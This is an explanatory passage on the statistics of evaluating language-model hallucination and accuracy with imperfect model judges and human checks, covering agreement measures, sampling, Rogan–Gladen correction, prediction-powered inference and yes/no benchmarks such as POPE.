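Running a model judge several times on the same response shows how often its label changes by chance, but doesn't reveal errors it makes every time. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge decided three times whether a response met a given criterion. Any two verdicts matched in about 95% of cases, and all three matched in about 92%. On medical criteria that some responses met and others didn't, agreement fell to 90.5%. A single run would therefore give a somewhat arbitrary label to several answers in every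 hundred.

Some judge outputs contain no usable label. In AICET's study, about 9.7% were malformed or missing. Dropping them without reporting it can distort a result if judges fail more often on difficult answers.

Judges may also favor some answers for reasons other than correctness. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes judges' preference for their own answers. This bias could affect Julka's main experiments, in which GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. As a check, Julka had Llama-3.3-70B, from a different developer, relabel the free-text answers, and the main comparisons held.

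### Matching first and judging the rest

Many studies combine string matching with a model judge. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026), a study of hallucination probes, first compares each TriviaQA answer with the list of accepted answers, ignoring case, and counts any match as truthful. The rest go to a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which labels them truthful, hallucinated or refused. If the judge returns no valid label, the researchers run it five more times and take the majority label. They exclude refusals and any answers that still have no label.

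Using string matching first and sending only the unmatched answers to a model judge saves money and gives the easy answers a reproducible label, while the judge can accept correct paraphrases that matching missed. But the judge can't correct false acceptances, because it doesn't receive the answers that matched. If an answer only has to contain the reference string to match, one that mentions Canberra but then chooses Sydney as Australia's capital stays labeled correct. A sample of matched answers therefore needs checking as well.

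For TruthfulQA, Derogar Odolou and colleagues skip string matching and send every answer to the judge, because a truthful answer may share few words with the reference. On one TriviaQA test set of 10,000 questions, Mistral-7B's answers included 218 refusals and 177 without a label. The probe's results therefore cover about 96% of the answers, a figure worth reporting with the score.

### Testing a judge against people

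In the test described in the first section, GPT-5-mini agreed with TruthfulQA's human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. Nearly all of its errors were false rejections, which affected 8.5% of the correct answers. According to *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the answers it wrongly rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. A model that hedges more than others would probably get a lower score from this judge, even if it were equally accurate.

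The 8.5% false rejection rate is for the whole protocol, including the recheck that removed 147 answers. If all 147 were correct, the judge's first pass falsely rejected 230 of 1,127 correct answers, or 20.4%. A study that copied the judge but not the recheck could therefore have a false rejection rate from about 8% to 20%. The test also doesn't cover the LongFact labels, which the judge produced without references.

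Judges can also err in the other direction, by accepting invalid feedback. AICET had 14 models assess feedback on the faulty programs. As a group, they accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Good feedback on a program can take many forms, so a judge can't just compare it with a short reference. This may partly explain why these results differ from GPT-5-mini's.

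Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch invalid outputs. If 90% of outputs are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right 88.9% of the time, while a program that accepts everything is right 90% of the time.

A second model judge can't replace human annotators. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges score outputs from 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. Sharing the structure of a scoring guide accounted for 62% of total agreement. The judges were scoring quality, which leaves more room for taste than comparing an output with a reference. Still, two judges that follow the same prompt and rely on the same surface cues will agree for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

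### Why kappa falls when nearly all answers are correct

Julka's second judge agreed with the first on 92–99% of answers, depending on the dataset and retrieval method. Cohen's kappa for the same comparisons ran from 0.52 to 0.97. The lowest kappa came from a medical question set on which the system got 94.6% of questions right and 12 wrong. When Julka restricted how the system looked up information, accuracy on that set fell to 67.0% and kappa rose to 0.89.

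In a constructed example, a model judge labels 400 answers whose true labels people have established. It marks 95% of correct answers correct and 95% of wrong answers wrong. Only the number of truly correct answers changes from case to case.

| Truly correct answers | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 | 95% | 50.0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
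| 320 of 400 | 95% | 66.2% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 86.5% | 0.63 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the judge accepts 361 of the 380 correct answers and one of the 20 wrong ones, 362 in all, or 90.5%. Two labelers who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on

$$p_e = 0.95 \times 0.905 + 0.05 \times 0.095 = 0.8645$$

of the answers. Chance alone then accounts for most of the agreement, which leaves a maximum improvement of only 0.1355. The judge achieves 0.0855 of it, so kappa is 0.63.

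In extreme cases, kappa is negative even though the raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests software that summarizes court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two raters who gave identical scores 78.6% of the time. Kappa was this low because nearly all the scores were the same. If both raters mark every answer correct, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

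The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 is one alternative to kappa, and *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing question-answering systems, reports both. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels it sets expected agreement to $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of items that the two labelers mark correct. This value shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

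The low kappa also reflects a real problem with the judge's labels. In the last row of the table, the judge rejects 38 answers, and 19 of them are correct. Half of its "wrong" labels are mistakes, which matters a great deal when researchers use those labels to test a hallucination detector. Kappa falls as this problem grows, while AC1 rises. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures. The most useful addition is the full table of counts, because readers can use it to calculate all of these measures, as well as sensitivity and specificity.

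### Drawing the sample for the human check

People can rarely check every label, so what a study can conclude depends on how it picks the answers to check. A simple random sample gives a direct estimate of the judge's error rate, and the study should report the sample size with it. Da and colleagues report that people checked their GPT-3.5 labels and found about 95% accurate, but they don't report how many answers were checked or how the errors split between false positives and false negatives. If 95 of 100 checked labels were right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 89% to 98%, compared with about 93% to 96% if 950 of 1,000 were right.

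Researchers often prefer to check answers on which two label sources disagree, since that is where errors concentrate. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers and a second judge disagrees on 100 of them. People check all 100 disputed answers and a random 100 of the 900 undisputed ones. They find that the first judge was wrong on 40 of the disputed answers and two of the others. That is 42 errors in 200 checks, or 21%, but it greatly overstates the judge's error rate because disputed answers make up half the sample and only a tenth of the data. The estimate has to weight each group $s$ by its real size:

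$$\hat{e} = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{N}\cdot\frac{x_s}{n_s} = 0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 5.8\%$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of answers in the group, $n_s$ the number checked and $x_s$ the number of errors found. With weighting, the enriched sample gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample of 200. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5. But people must still check some answers on which the judges agree. If the researchers had assumed that agreement meant correctness, they would have missed an estimated 18 errors that both judges made, nearly a third of the total.

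Sampling by the judge's own label needs the same care. Suppose the judge rejects 100 of 1,000 answers. People check all 100 and find that 60 are wrong, then check 100 of the 900 accepted answers and find two wrong. Without weights, the judge has a sensitivity of 71% (98 of 138 correct answers) and a specificity of 97% (60 of 62 wrong ones). But each accepted answer that people checked represents nine accepted answers. With weights, sensitivity is 96% and specificity is 77%, so the judge is worse at identifying wrong answers than correct ones, the opposite of the unweighted result.

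Answers to the same question can also share difficulties, so their labels may not be independent. *NPCBench* (2026), which tests models' reasoning about a cancer of the nose and throat, compares four judges with physicians on 1,013 labels. Physicians marked 456 criteria as met and 557 as not met, so sensitivity and specificity are each estimated from hundreds of labels. However, the labels come from 54 responses to only six patient cases. The study therefore computes confidence intervals by case and reports how agreement changes when each case is left out in turn. Treating the labels as 1,013 independent observations would probably make the result look too certain.

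### Faulty reference answers

All these checks can mislabel the same answer if the reference answer is wrong, and the share of apparent errors that are spurious grows as models improve. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of SimpleQA questions have a faulty reference, which would be 30 in a set of 1,000. If a faulty reference always causes a correct answer to be rejected, a model that answers 60% of the 1,000 questions correctly has 400 real errors and about 18 false rejections, so only about 4% of its apparent errors are spurious. A model that answers 97% correctly has 30 real errors and about 29 false rejections, so about half of its apparent errors are spurious.

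One way to find such questions is to look for answers that a judge rejects with the reference and accepts without it. The counts in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* allow this. Llama-3.3-70B gave 4,000 answers to SQuAD questions in the detector's training set, and GPT-5-mini initially rejected 2,307 of them. On the recheck, without the reference, it considered 954 of these correct, or 41%. The treatment of those 954 answers has a large effect on the apparent hallucination rate:

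- 57.7% if they count as hallucinations
- 44.4% if the study discards them, as this one did
- 33.8% if they count as correct

The disagreements between the model judge and the reference answers can't all come from faulty references. SQuAD's question writers had a particular passage in front of them, but the study asked the questions without it, so a question may have several good answers. The judge may also share the answering model's misconceptions. Someone has to look up the facts to tell these cases apart.

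Confident "errors" are another good place to look for bad questions. Julka examined seven answers that the study had labeled wrong even though the system gave the same answer five times and no other check raised a warning. Two of the seven questions were ambiguous or contested. One asked when an institution was founded, which depended on whether a predecessor counted. The other asked for a subjective comparison of what someone was "more known for". The seven cases were what remained of 141 consistent errors, so two in seven is not an estimate of the fault rate for the whole dataset. The result does suggest that reading such cases is an efficient way to find faults.

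When an audit finds a faulty reference answer, researchers should correct it or drop the question and then rescore every model, as the Dutch puzzle study did with its extended answer key.

### How a laboratory checks its factuality grader

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety and evaluation report released with the model in 2025, measures factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. These prompts have no reference answers, so OpenAI used a model with web access to extract claims from each answer and check them. OpenAI reports that this grader labelled 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the earlier model o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. The grader found at least one major error in 4.8%, 22.0% and 20.6% of their answers, respectively.

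To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

That 75% agreement is hard to convert into an error rate for the published figures. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims incorrect, so 25% disagreement in a random sample of a model's claims would mean that people rejected at least 12% of the claims after the grader had accepted them. Either people rejected many true claims, or the sample contained far more suspected errors than ordinary answers do. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and the older models is large enough that it may well remain under either explanation, but the 4.5% figure could be far off. Knowing how OpenAI chose the claims and how many disagreements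 went in each direction would reduce the uncertainty.

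## Estimating an accuracy or hallucination rate from imperfect labels

A human-checked sample shows how often a model judge, or any other label source, rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. With those two error rates, researchers can calculate how far the labels shift a measured accuracy and, within limits, correct for it.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Let $t$ be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the correct answers and falsely accepts a share $1-q_0$ of the wrong ones, so the expected measured accuracy is

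$$p = q_1 t + (1-q_0)(1-t)$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gets 900 right. The judge accepts 810 of those and 20 of the 100 wrong answers, 830 in all. Model B gets 500 right, and the judge accepts 450 of those and 100 of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
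|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Measured accuracy | 83% | 55% | 28 points |
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Measured hallucination rate | 17% | 45% | 28 points |

Model A makes a fifth as many errors as model B, but the labels suggest more than a third as many.

Rearranging the formula shows why the gap shrinks:

$$p = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,t$$

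This is a straight line with slope $q_0+q_1-1$, called Youden's $J$. Here $J$ is 0.7, so the measured gap between two models is 70% of the true gap. The models keep their order as long as $J$ is positive and the judge has the same error rates for both.

The measured accuracy is right at only one point, where false rejections and false acceptances cancel:

$$t = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 67\%$$

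This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 67% and underestimates it when the true value is above 67%. A researcher who tests the judge on a model with 67% accuracy will find the accuracy estimate almost perfect, but will get a hallucination rate that is far too high when using the same judge on a better model. A model that made no errors would appear to hallucinate in 10% of its answers.

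Even a good judge can make a strong model's hallucination rate look higher than it is. As a judge on TruthfulQA, GPT-5-mini had a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 99.5% for correct answers. With those values, a true hallucination rate of 10% would appear as 17.6%.

A label source that is poor for judging individual answers can still be good for estimating a rate, because its errors can cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four models recommended films, toys or businesses that weren't in a given catalog. Each label recorded whether a recommended title matched a catalog entry. Ravikumar compared six candidate label sources with 201 human judgments, using F1 (the harmonic mean of the labels' precision and recall) and net bias (the share of items the source labeled as matches minus the share the human did).

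F1 was a poor guide to how well a labeling method estimated the share of real items. Accepting every title scored 0.78, better than exact match at 0.66. A popular word-overlap rule scored 0.86, close to a model judge's 0.90, but on Amazon toys it overstated the share of real items by 28 percentage points, while the judge was off by one point. The judge mislabeled 17 of the 78 Amazon items, but its false rejections outnumbered its false acceptances by only one, so the errors nearly canceled out. The same labels would be a weak basis for testing a hallucination detector, because that test depends on each individual label.

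### Reversing the formula

Solving the measured-accuracy formula for $t$ gives an estimate of true accuracy:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives $(0.83-0.2)/0.7 = 90\%$ for model A and $(0.55-0.2)/0.7 = 50\%$ for model B.

The estimate exceeds 100% whenever the measured accuracy is higher than the judge's sensitivity, and falls below zero whenever it is lower than the false acceptance rate. Neither should happen if the error rates are exactly right, but researchers only have estimates of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the judge labels $n$ answers, and people separately check $m_1$ correct answers and $m_0$ wrong ones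 to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{t}) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{t})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{t}^{\,2}\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The first term comes from judging a limited number of answers, and the other two from estimating specificity and sensitivity. For model A, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human-checked answers of each kind, the three terms in the numerator are:

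| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judged answers | 0.000141 | 16% |
| Specificity, from 100 wrong answers | 0.000016 | 2% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | 0.000729 | 82% |

The standard error is the square root of their sum, divided by 0.7, or 4.3 points. The corrected accuracy is therefore 90% ± 8.3 points at 95% confidence. A study that ignored judge error would report 83% ± 2.3 points, a much narrower interval that doesn't contain the true value.

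Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, roughly by adding one success and one failure to each count. The adjusted interval runs from about 83% to 100%. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did unless the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

### Where to spend the human checks

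For model A, judging 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 shrinks the interval only from ±8.3 to ±7.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's sensitivity. Sensitivity matters so much because 90% of the answers are correct, and the judge can wrongly reject any of them.

Lee and colleagues suggest checking a few answers of each kind first, then dividing the rest of the budget so that

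$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}\; m_1$$

For model A, this rule splits 200 checks into 155 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, which narrows the interval to ±7.1 points. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges.

Researchers don't know which answers are wrong until they check them. Finding 100 wrong answers from a model with 90% accuracy would take about 1,000 checks, unless the researchers borrowed wrong answers from a weaker model. However, a random sample of 200 of model A's answers would contain about 180 correct and 20 wrong ones, which gives a margin of error of ±7.0 points without any planning.

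However, a random sample of 200 human labels can estimate accuracy by itself, and for model A it gives 90% ± 4.2 points. The researchers would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only if both rates are above about 85%, even with unlimited judged answers. If both rates are 90%, it does so only when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. With this correction, the judge in the running example can at best tie with human labels alone, and only for a model with an accuracy of 57%.

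### Prediction-powered inference

A second method doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any study that combines a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions, in fields from astronomy to ecology. To estimate model A's accuracy, it works as follows:

1. The judge labels 1,000 answers and accepts 83% of them.
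2. People label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same model's output. They find 180 correct.
3. The judge labels the same 200 answers and accepts 166: 162 of the correct ones and four of the wrong ones.
4. The judge's average error on this sample is 83% − 90%, or −7 points.
5. Subtracting that error from the first result gives 83% + 7% = 90%.

If the human-labeled answers are a random sample (or a weighted one, as in the previous section), the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes the interval wider.

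The basic version still trusts the judge too much in some cases. For model A, the judge mislabels 11% of the answers, while the model gets only 10% of them wrong, so the judge's errors vary more from sample to sample than the accuracy itself. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

$$\hat{t} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{judged}} - \hat{p}_{\text{checked}})$$

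Here $\bar{h}$ is the share of human-checked answers that people marked correct, and the two $\hat{p}$ values are the shares of unchecked and checked answers that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts 85% of the unchecked answers but 83% of the checked ones, the checked sample was probably a little harder than average, so the method adds $\lambda$ times the 2-point difference to $\bar{h}$. When $\lambda$ is 0 the judge has no effect, and when it is 1 the result is the basic method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one guarantees a variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

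Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give the following 95% intervals for the running example, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 more that both people and the judge label:

| Method | Model A (true accuracy 90%) | Model B (true accuracy 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | 83% ± 2.3 | 55% ± 3.1 |
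| Rogan–Gladen | 90% ± 7.0 | 50% ± 8.3 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 90% ± 5.1 | 50% ± 6.2 |
| Human labels only | 90% ± 4.2 | 50% ± 6.9 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 90% ± 3.6 | 50% ± 5.3 |

For model A, the best weight is 0.37, and the 1,000 judge labels are worth about 70 extra human labels. For model B, they are worth about 140. The judge labels save a useful amount of human labeling, but much less than one human label per judged answer.

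### Comparing the two approaches

Chen and colleagues prove that the table's ranking of the three corrections holds generally. In large samples, basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and for yes/no labels PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible variance. In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

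They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 human votes, and the methods could use only a random 10% of them, along with labels from a judge model, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals based on raw judge labels never contained the true value.

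These judges were close to useless, with values of $q_0+q_1$ between 1.14 and 1.46. The standard formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. PPI++ avoided the problems that Rogan–Gladen had, but using the judges apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen on different grounds. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when the human-checked answers have a different true accuracy from the answers under test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets. Suppose researchers check 200 of model B's answers and use them to correct model A's score. The judge overstates model B's accuracy by 5 points, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 5 points from the judge's 83% score for model A and gives 78%. Rogan–Gladen uses model B's answers only to estimate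 the judge's two error rates and gives the correct figure, 90%.

The choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen therefore depends mostly on where the human labels come from. PPI++ is better when they come from a fresh random sample of the tested model's outputs. If the only labels are from an old sample of another model's outputs, only Rogan–Gladen can work, and it requires the judge to make errors at the same rates for both models.

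When human labels are very scarce, accepting a small bias can reduce the total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range derived from the human labels. This stops a few unrepresentative labels from pulling the estimate to an implausible value. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative.

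### Modeling the grader's bias with regression

A single pair of error rates says little about why a judge errs. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to separate the effects of the grader, the model that wrote the answer, the question and the answer's length. Their examples mostly use scores from 1 to 10. For labels of correct or incorrect, a simple version is

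$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 GM$$

where $G$ is +1 if a model judge gave the label and −1 if a person did, and $M$ is +1 for answers by model A and −1 for answers by model B. Then $2\beta_1$ is the average difference in leniency between judge and person, and $2\beta_2$ is the average difference between the two models. The interaction $\beta_3$ shows whether the judge sees a different gap between the models than people do.

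The framework is Bayesian and combines the data with mild prior assumptions to give a range of plausible values for each effect. When there are many graders, it groups them into people and model judges, so the estimate for a grader with few labels also draws on data from the rest of the group. To test for length bias in comparisons of two answers, Dubois and colleagues add the difference in length as a predictor and let its effect vary by grader.

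One of their examples shows what the regression adds to an agreement score. A standard measure of agreement between graders came out below zero, which suggests they agreed less than they would by chance. The regression showed that people consistently gave higher scores than the model judges but ranked the questions similarly. After the researchers removed each grader's average leniency from the predicted scores, agreement rose substantially. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in real judges.

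When the labels are only correct or incorrect, the interaction $\beta_3$ can be nonzero even if the judge favors neither model. In the running example, the judge has the same error rates for both models, but the gap between the models on the regression's scale is 2.2 by human labels and 1.4 by the judge's. Any imperfect judge shrinks the gap in this way. The shrinkage makes $\beta_3$ negative, which could be mistaken for a bias against model A. To find out whether a judge favors one model, researchers have to compare its sensitivity and specificity for each model.

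### When the judge is close to chance

If $q_0+q_1 = 1$, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its labels contain no information about accuracy and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero. Close to that point, the formula's estimates are very unstable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the true gap of 40 points between models A and B shrinks to 8. The formula corrects this by dividing the measured gap by 0.2, which also multiplies the sampling error by five.

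Corrected scores above 100% can indicate a problem with the correction. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of model judges, the correction pushed 30 of 35 scores above 100%. For 28 of them, the entire confidence interval was above 100%, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The formula's assumptions probably didn't fit the data. Rounding such scores down to 100% would hide the problem.

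Correcting for a good judge's errors can also give impossible results if the true rate is near zero. For Amazon toys, Ravikumar's correction changed the range of hallucination rates only from 49–61% to 44–65%, although each corrected rate has an uncertainty of about ±17 points by Lee and colleagues' formula. For films, three of the four corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar blames the specificity estimate, which used only three human labels. But the judge's one error on the 43 films was a false rejection, which puts its estimated false rejection rate at 2.5%. Three of the models had raw hallucination rates of 2.0% or less, so subtracting the expected false rejections made their corrected rates negative. Measuring a hallucination rate of 1% this way would take far more than 43 checks.

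### When the error rates come from another model

Suppose a third model, C, is also 90% accurate but hedges its answers, which lowers the judge's sensitivity on them from 0.9 to 0.8. Its measured accuracy is 74%. If researchers correct this with the judge's error rates on model A's answers, they get 77%. The 10-point difference in sensitivity causes a 13-point error because the correction divides by $J$.

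*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong such estimates can be with real judges. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points.

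| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so applying Qwen's error rates to both models made a wrong conclusion look even stronger. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the human-checked sample, so much of its error may come from chance differences between that sample and the other questions.

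These judges had a harder task than comparing a short answer with a reference, so their error rates may not be typical. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference, before sharing error rates between models. That check can miss a problem, as it did on math questions, where the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates estimated Gemma's accuracy as 8.9 points lower than the other model's, with an interval that excluded zero.

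The same problem arises within a single model's answers if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on long answers and the human-checked sample contains mostly short ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group's result, and combining the results in proportion to group size. Calibration studies can likewise correct each confidence bin separately, but every extra group or bin needs its own human labels.

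### When the human labels are wrong

Both corrections assume the human label is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people make mistakes, the estimated sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's agreement with people rather than its accuracy.

Suppose the annotators mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the judge. They would mark 86% of model A's answers as correct instead of 90%. The judge's apparent sensitivity would hardly change, at 89.6%, but its apparent specificity would fall from 80% to 57.5%. Specificity falls this much because model A gives so few wrong answers that about a third of the answers labeled wrong are actually correct. With these values, Rogan–Gladen turns the measured 83% into 86%, and so does prediction-powered inference. This is the rate the annotators would have found if they had labeled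 every answer.

The distorted error rates also don't transfer to other models. If researchers used them to correct model B's measured accuracy of 55%, they would get 27%, but its true accuracy is 50%. Rogan–Gladen's main advantage, that it can reuse an old human-checked sample, therefore depends on very accurate human labels.

If researchers know the annotators' error rates, they can correct for those as well. In the example, applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the human labels gives $(0.86+0.95-1)/0.9 = 90\%$. Correcting the judge's error rates in the same way also requires that the annotators and the judge make their mistakes independently, which they don't if both rely on the same faulty reference answer.

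*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the truth from several imperfect labels without any trusted ones. The labels may be biased and unequally accurate, but their errors must be independent of one another once the method accounts for the true label and for recorded features such as the topic. Model judges with similar training and the same prompt are unlikely to meet that condition, and it is hard to tell whether they do without trusted labels.

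## Counting hallucinations with yes/no questions and refusals

A study that asks only yes/no questions needs no matching rule or judge, so it has no judge errors to correct for. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) prefer such questions in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* because scoring free text often depends on a model judge. The format is popular in tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

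Using yes/no questions also changes what the study measures. The question supplies a claim, such as that a photo contains a dog, and the model only has to recognize whether the claim is true. It might never have mentioned a dog on its own. Guessing gets 50% on a balanced test, so a score of 60% is only 10 points above chance. If a "yes" to a false claim counts as a hallucination, a model that tends to say yes will appear to hallucinate a lot.

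### A test built from existing annotations

POPE, introduced in 2023, consists of yes/no questions about whether a given object is in an image. Its most common version, as described in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset whose annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with six questions. Three are about objects the annotators marked, so the labelled answer is "yes", and three are about objects they didn't mark, so the labelled answer is "no".

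POPE has three sets of "no" questions, all about objects not marked in the picture. The random set uses any of these objects, and the popular set uses the ones most common in the dataset. The adversarial set uses objects that often appear together with those in the picture, such as a chair when there is a dining table. Each set has 1,500 "no" questions, and all three share the same 1,500 "yes" questions.

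POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of "yes" questions to which it says yes). A program that always says yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 67\%$$

Flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 50%, and always saying no gives 0%. Always saying yes gives a higher F1 than either, even though all three strategies are right half the time.

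This bias also affects good models. Suppose two models each answer 100 "yes" and 100 "no" questions. The first gets 95 of the "yes" questions and 75 of the "no" questions right, and the second gets 75 and 95 right. Both are 85% accurate, but the first has an F1 of 86% with 25 hallucinations, and the second has an F1 of 83% with five.

Something similar happened among the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. With POPE's original keys, InternVL2.5-26B and the larger InternVL2.5-78B were almost equally accurate, at 89.5% and 89.4%, but the 26B model ranked first by F1 and the 78B model ranked twelfth. The 26B model said yes to 54% of the questions, compared with 44% for the 78B model, and falsely reported objects more than three times as often.

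### The tendency to say yes

A model's bias towards "yes" depends on the questions. Chan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model that researchers still study widely. On Winoground, which asks whether a caption fits an image, the model answered "yes" 95% of the time, although the answer key is "yes" for only half the questions. It answered "yes" 92% of the time on SugarCrepe, another balanced caption test, and 90% of the time on HallusionBench, where the answer key is "yes" for only 42% of the questions. On POPE, it answered "yes" to 50% of the questions in the random set, 52% in the popular set and 58% in the adversarial set.

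Part of the tendency to say yes is independent of the picture. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, used a version of POPE built on another image collection and found that models often said yes even when they received no image.

The wording of a question can also change the apparent hallucination rate, even when the images and answer key stay the same. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched the web-scale image collection ReLAION-5B for photographs in which a model reports an absent object, then asked about these photographs in 11 ways. PaliGemma, a small open model, answered yes 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time when asked "Is [object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training.

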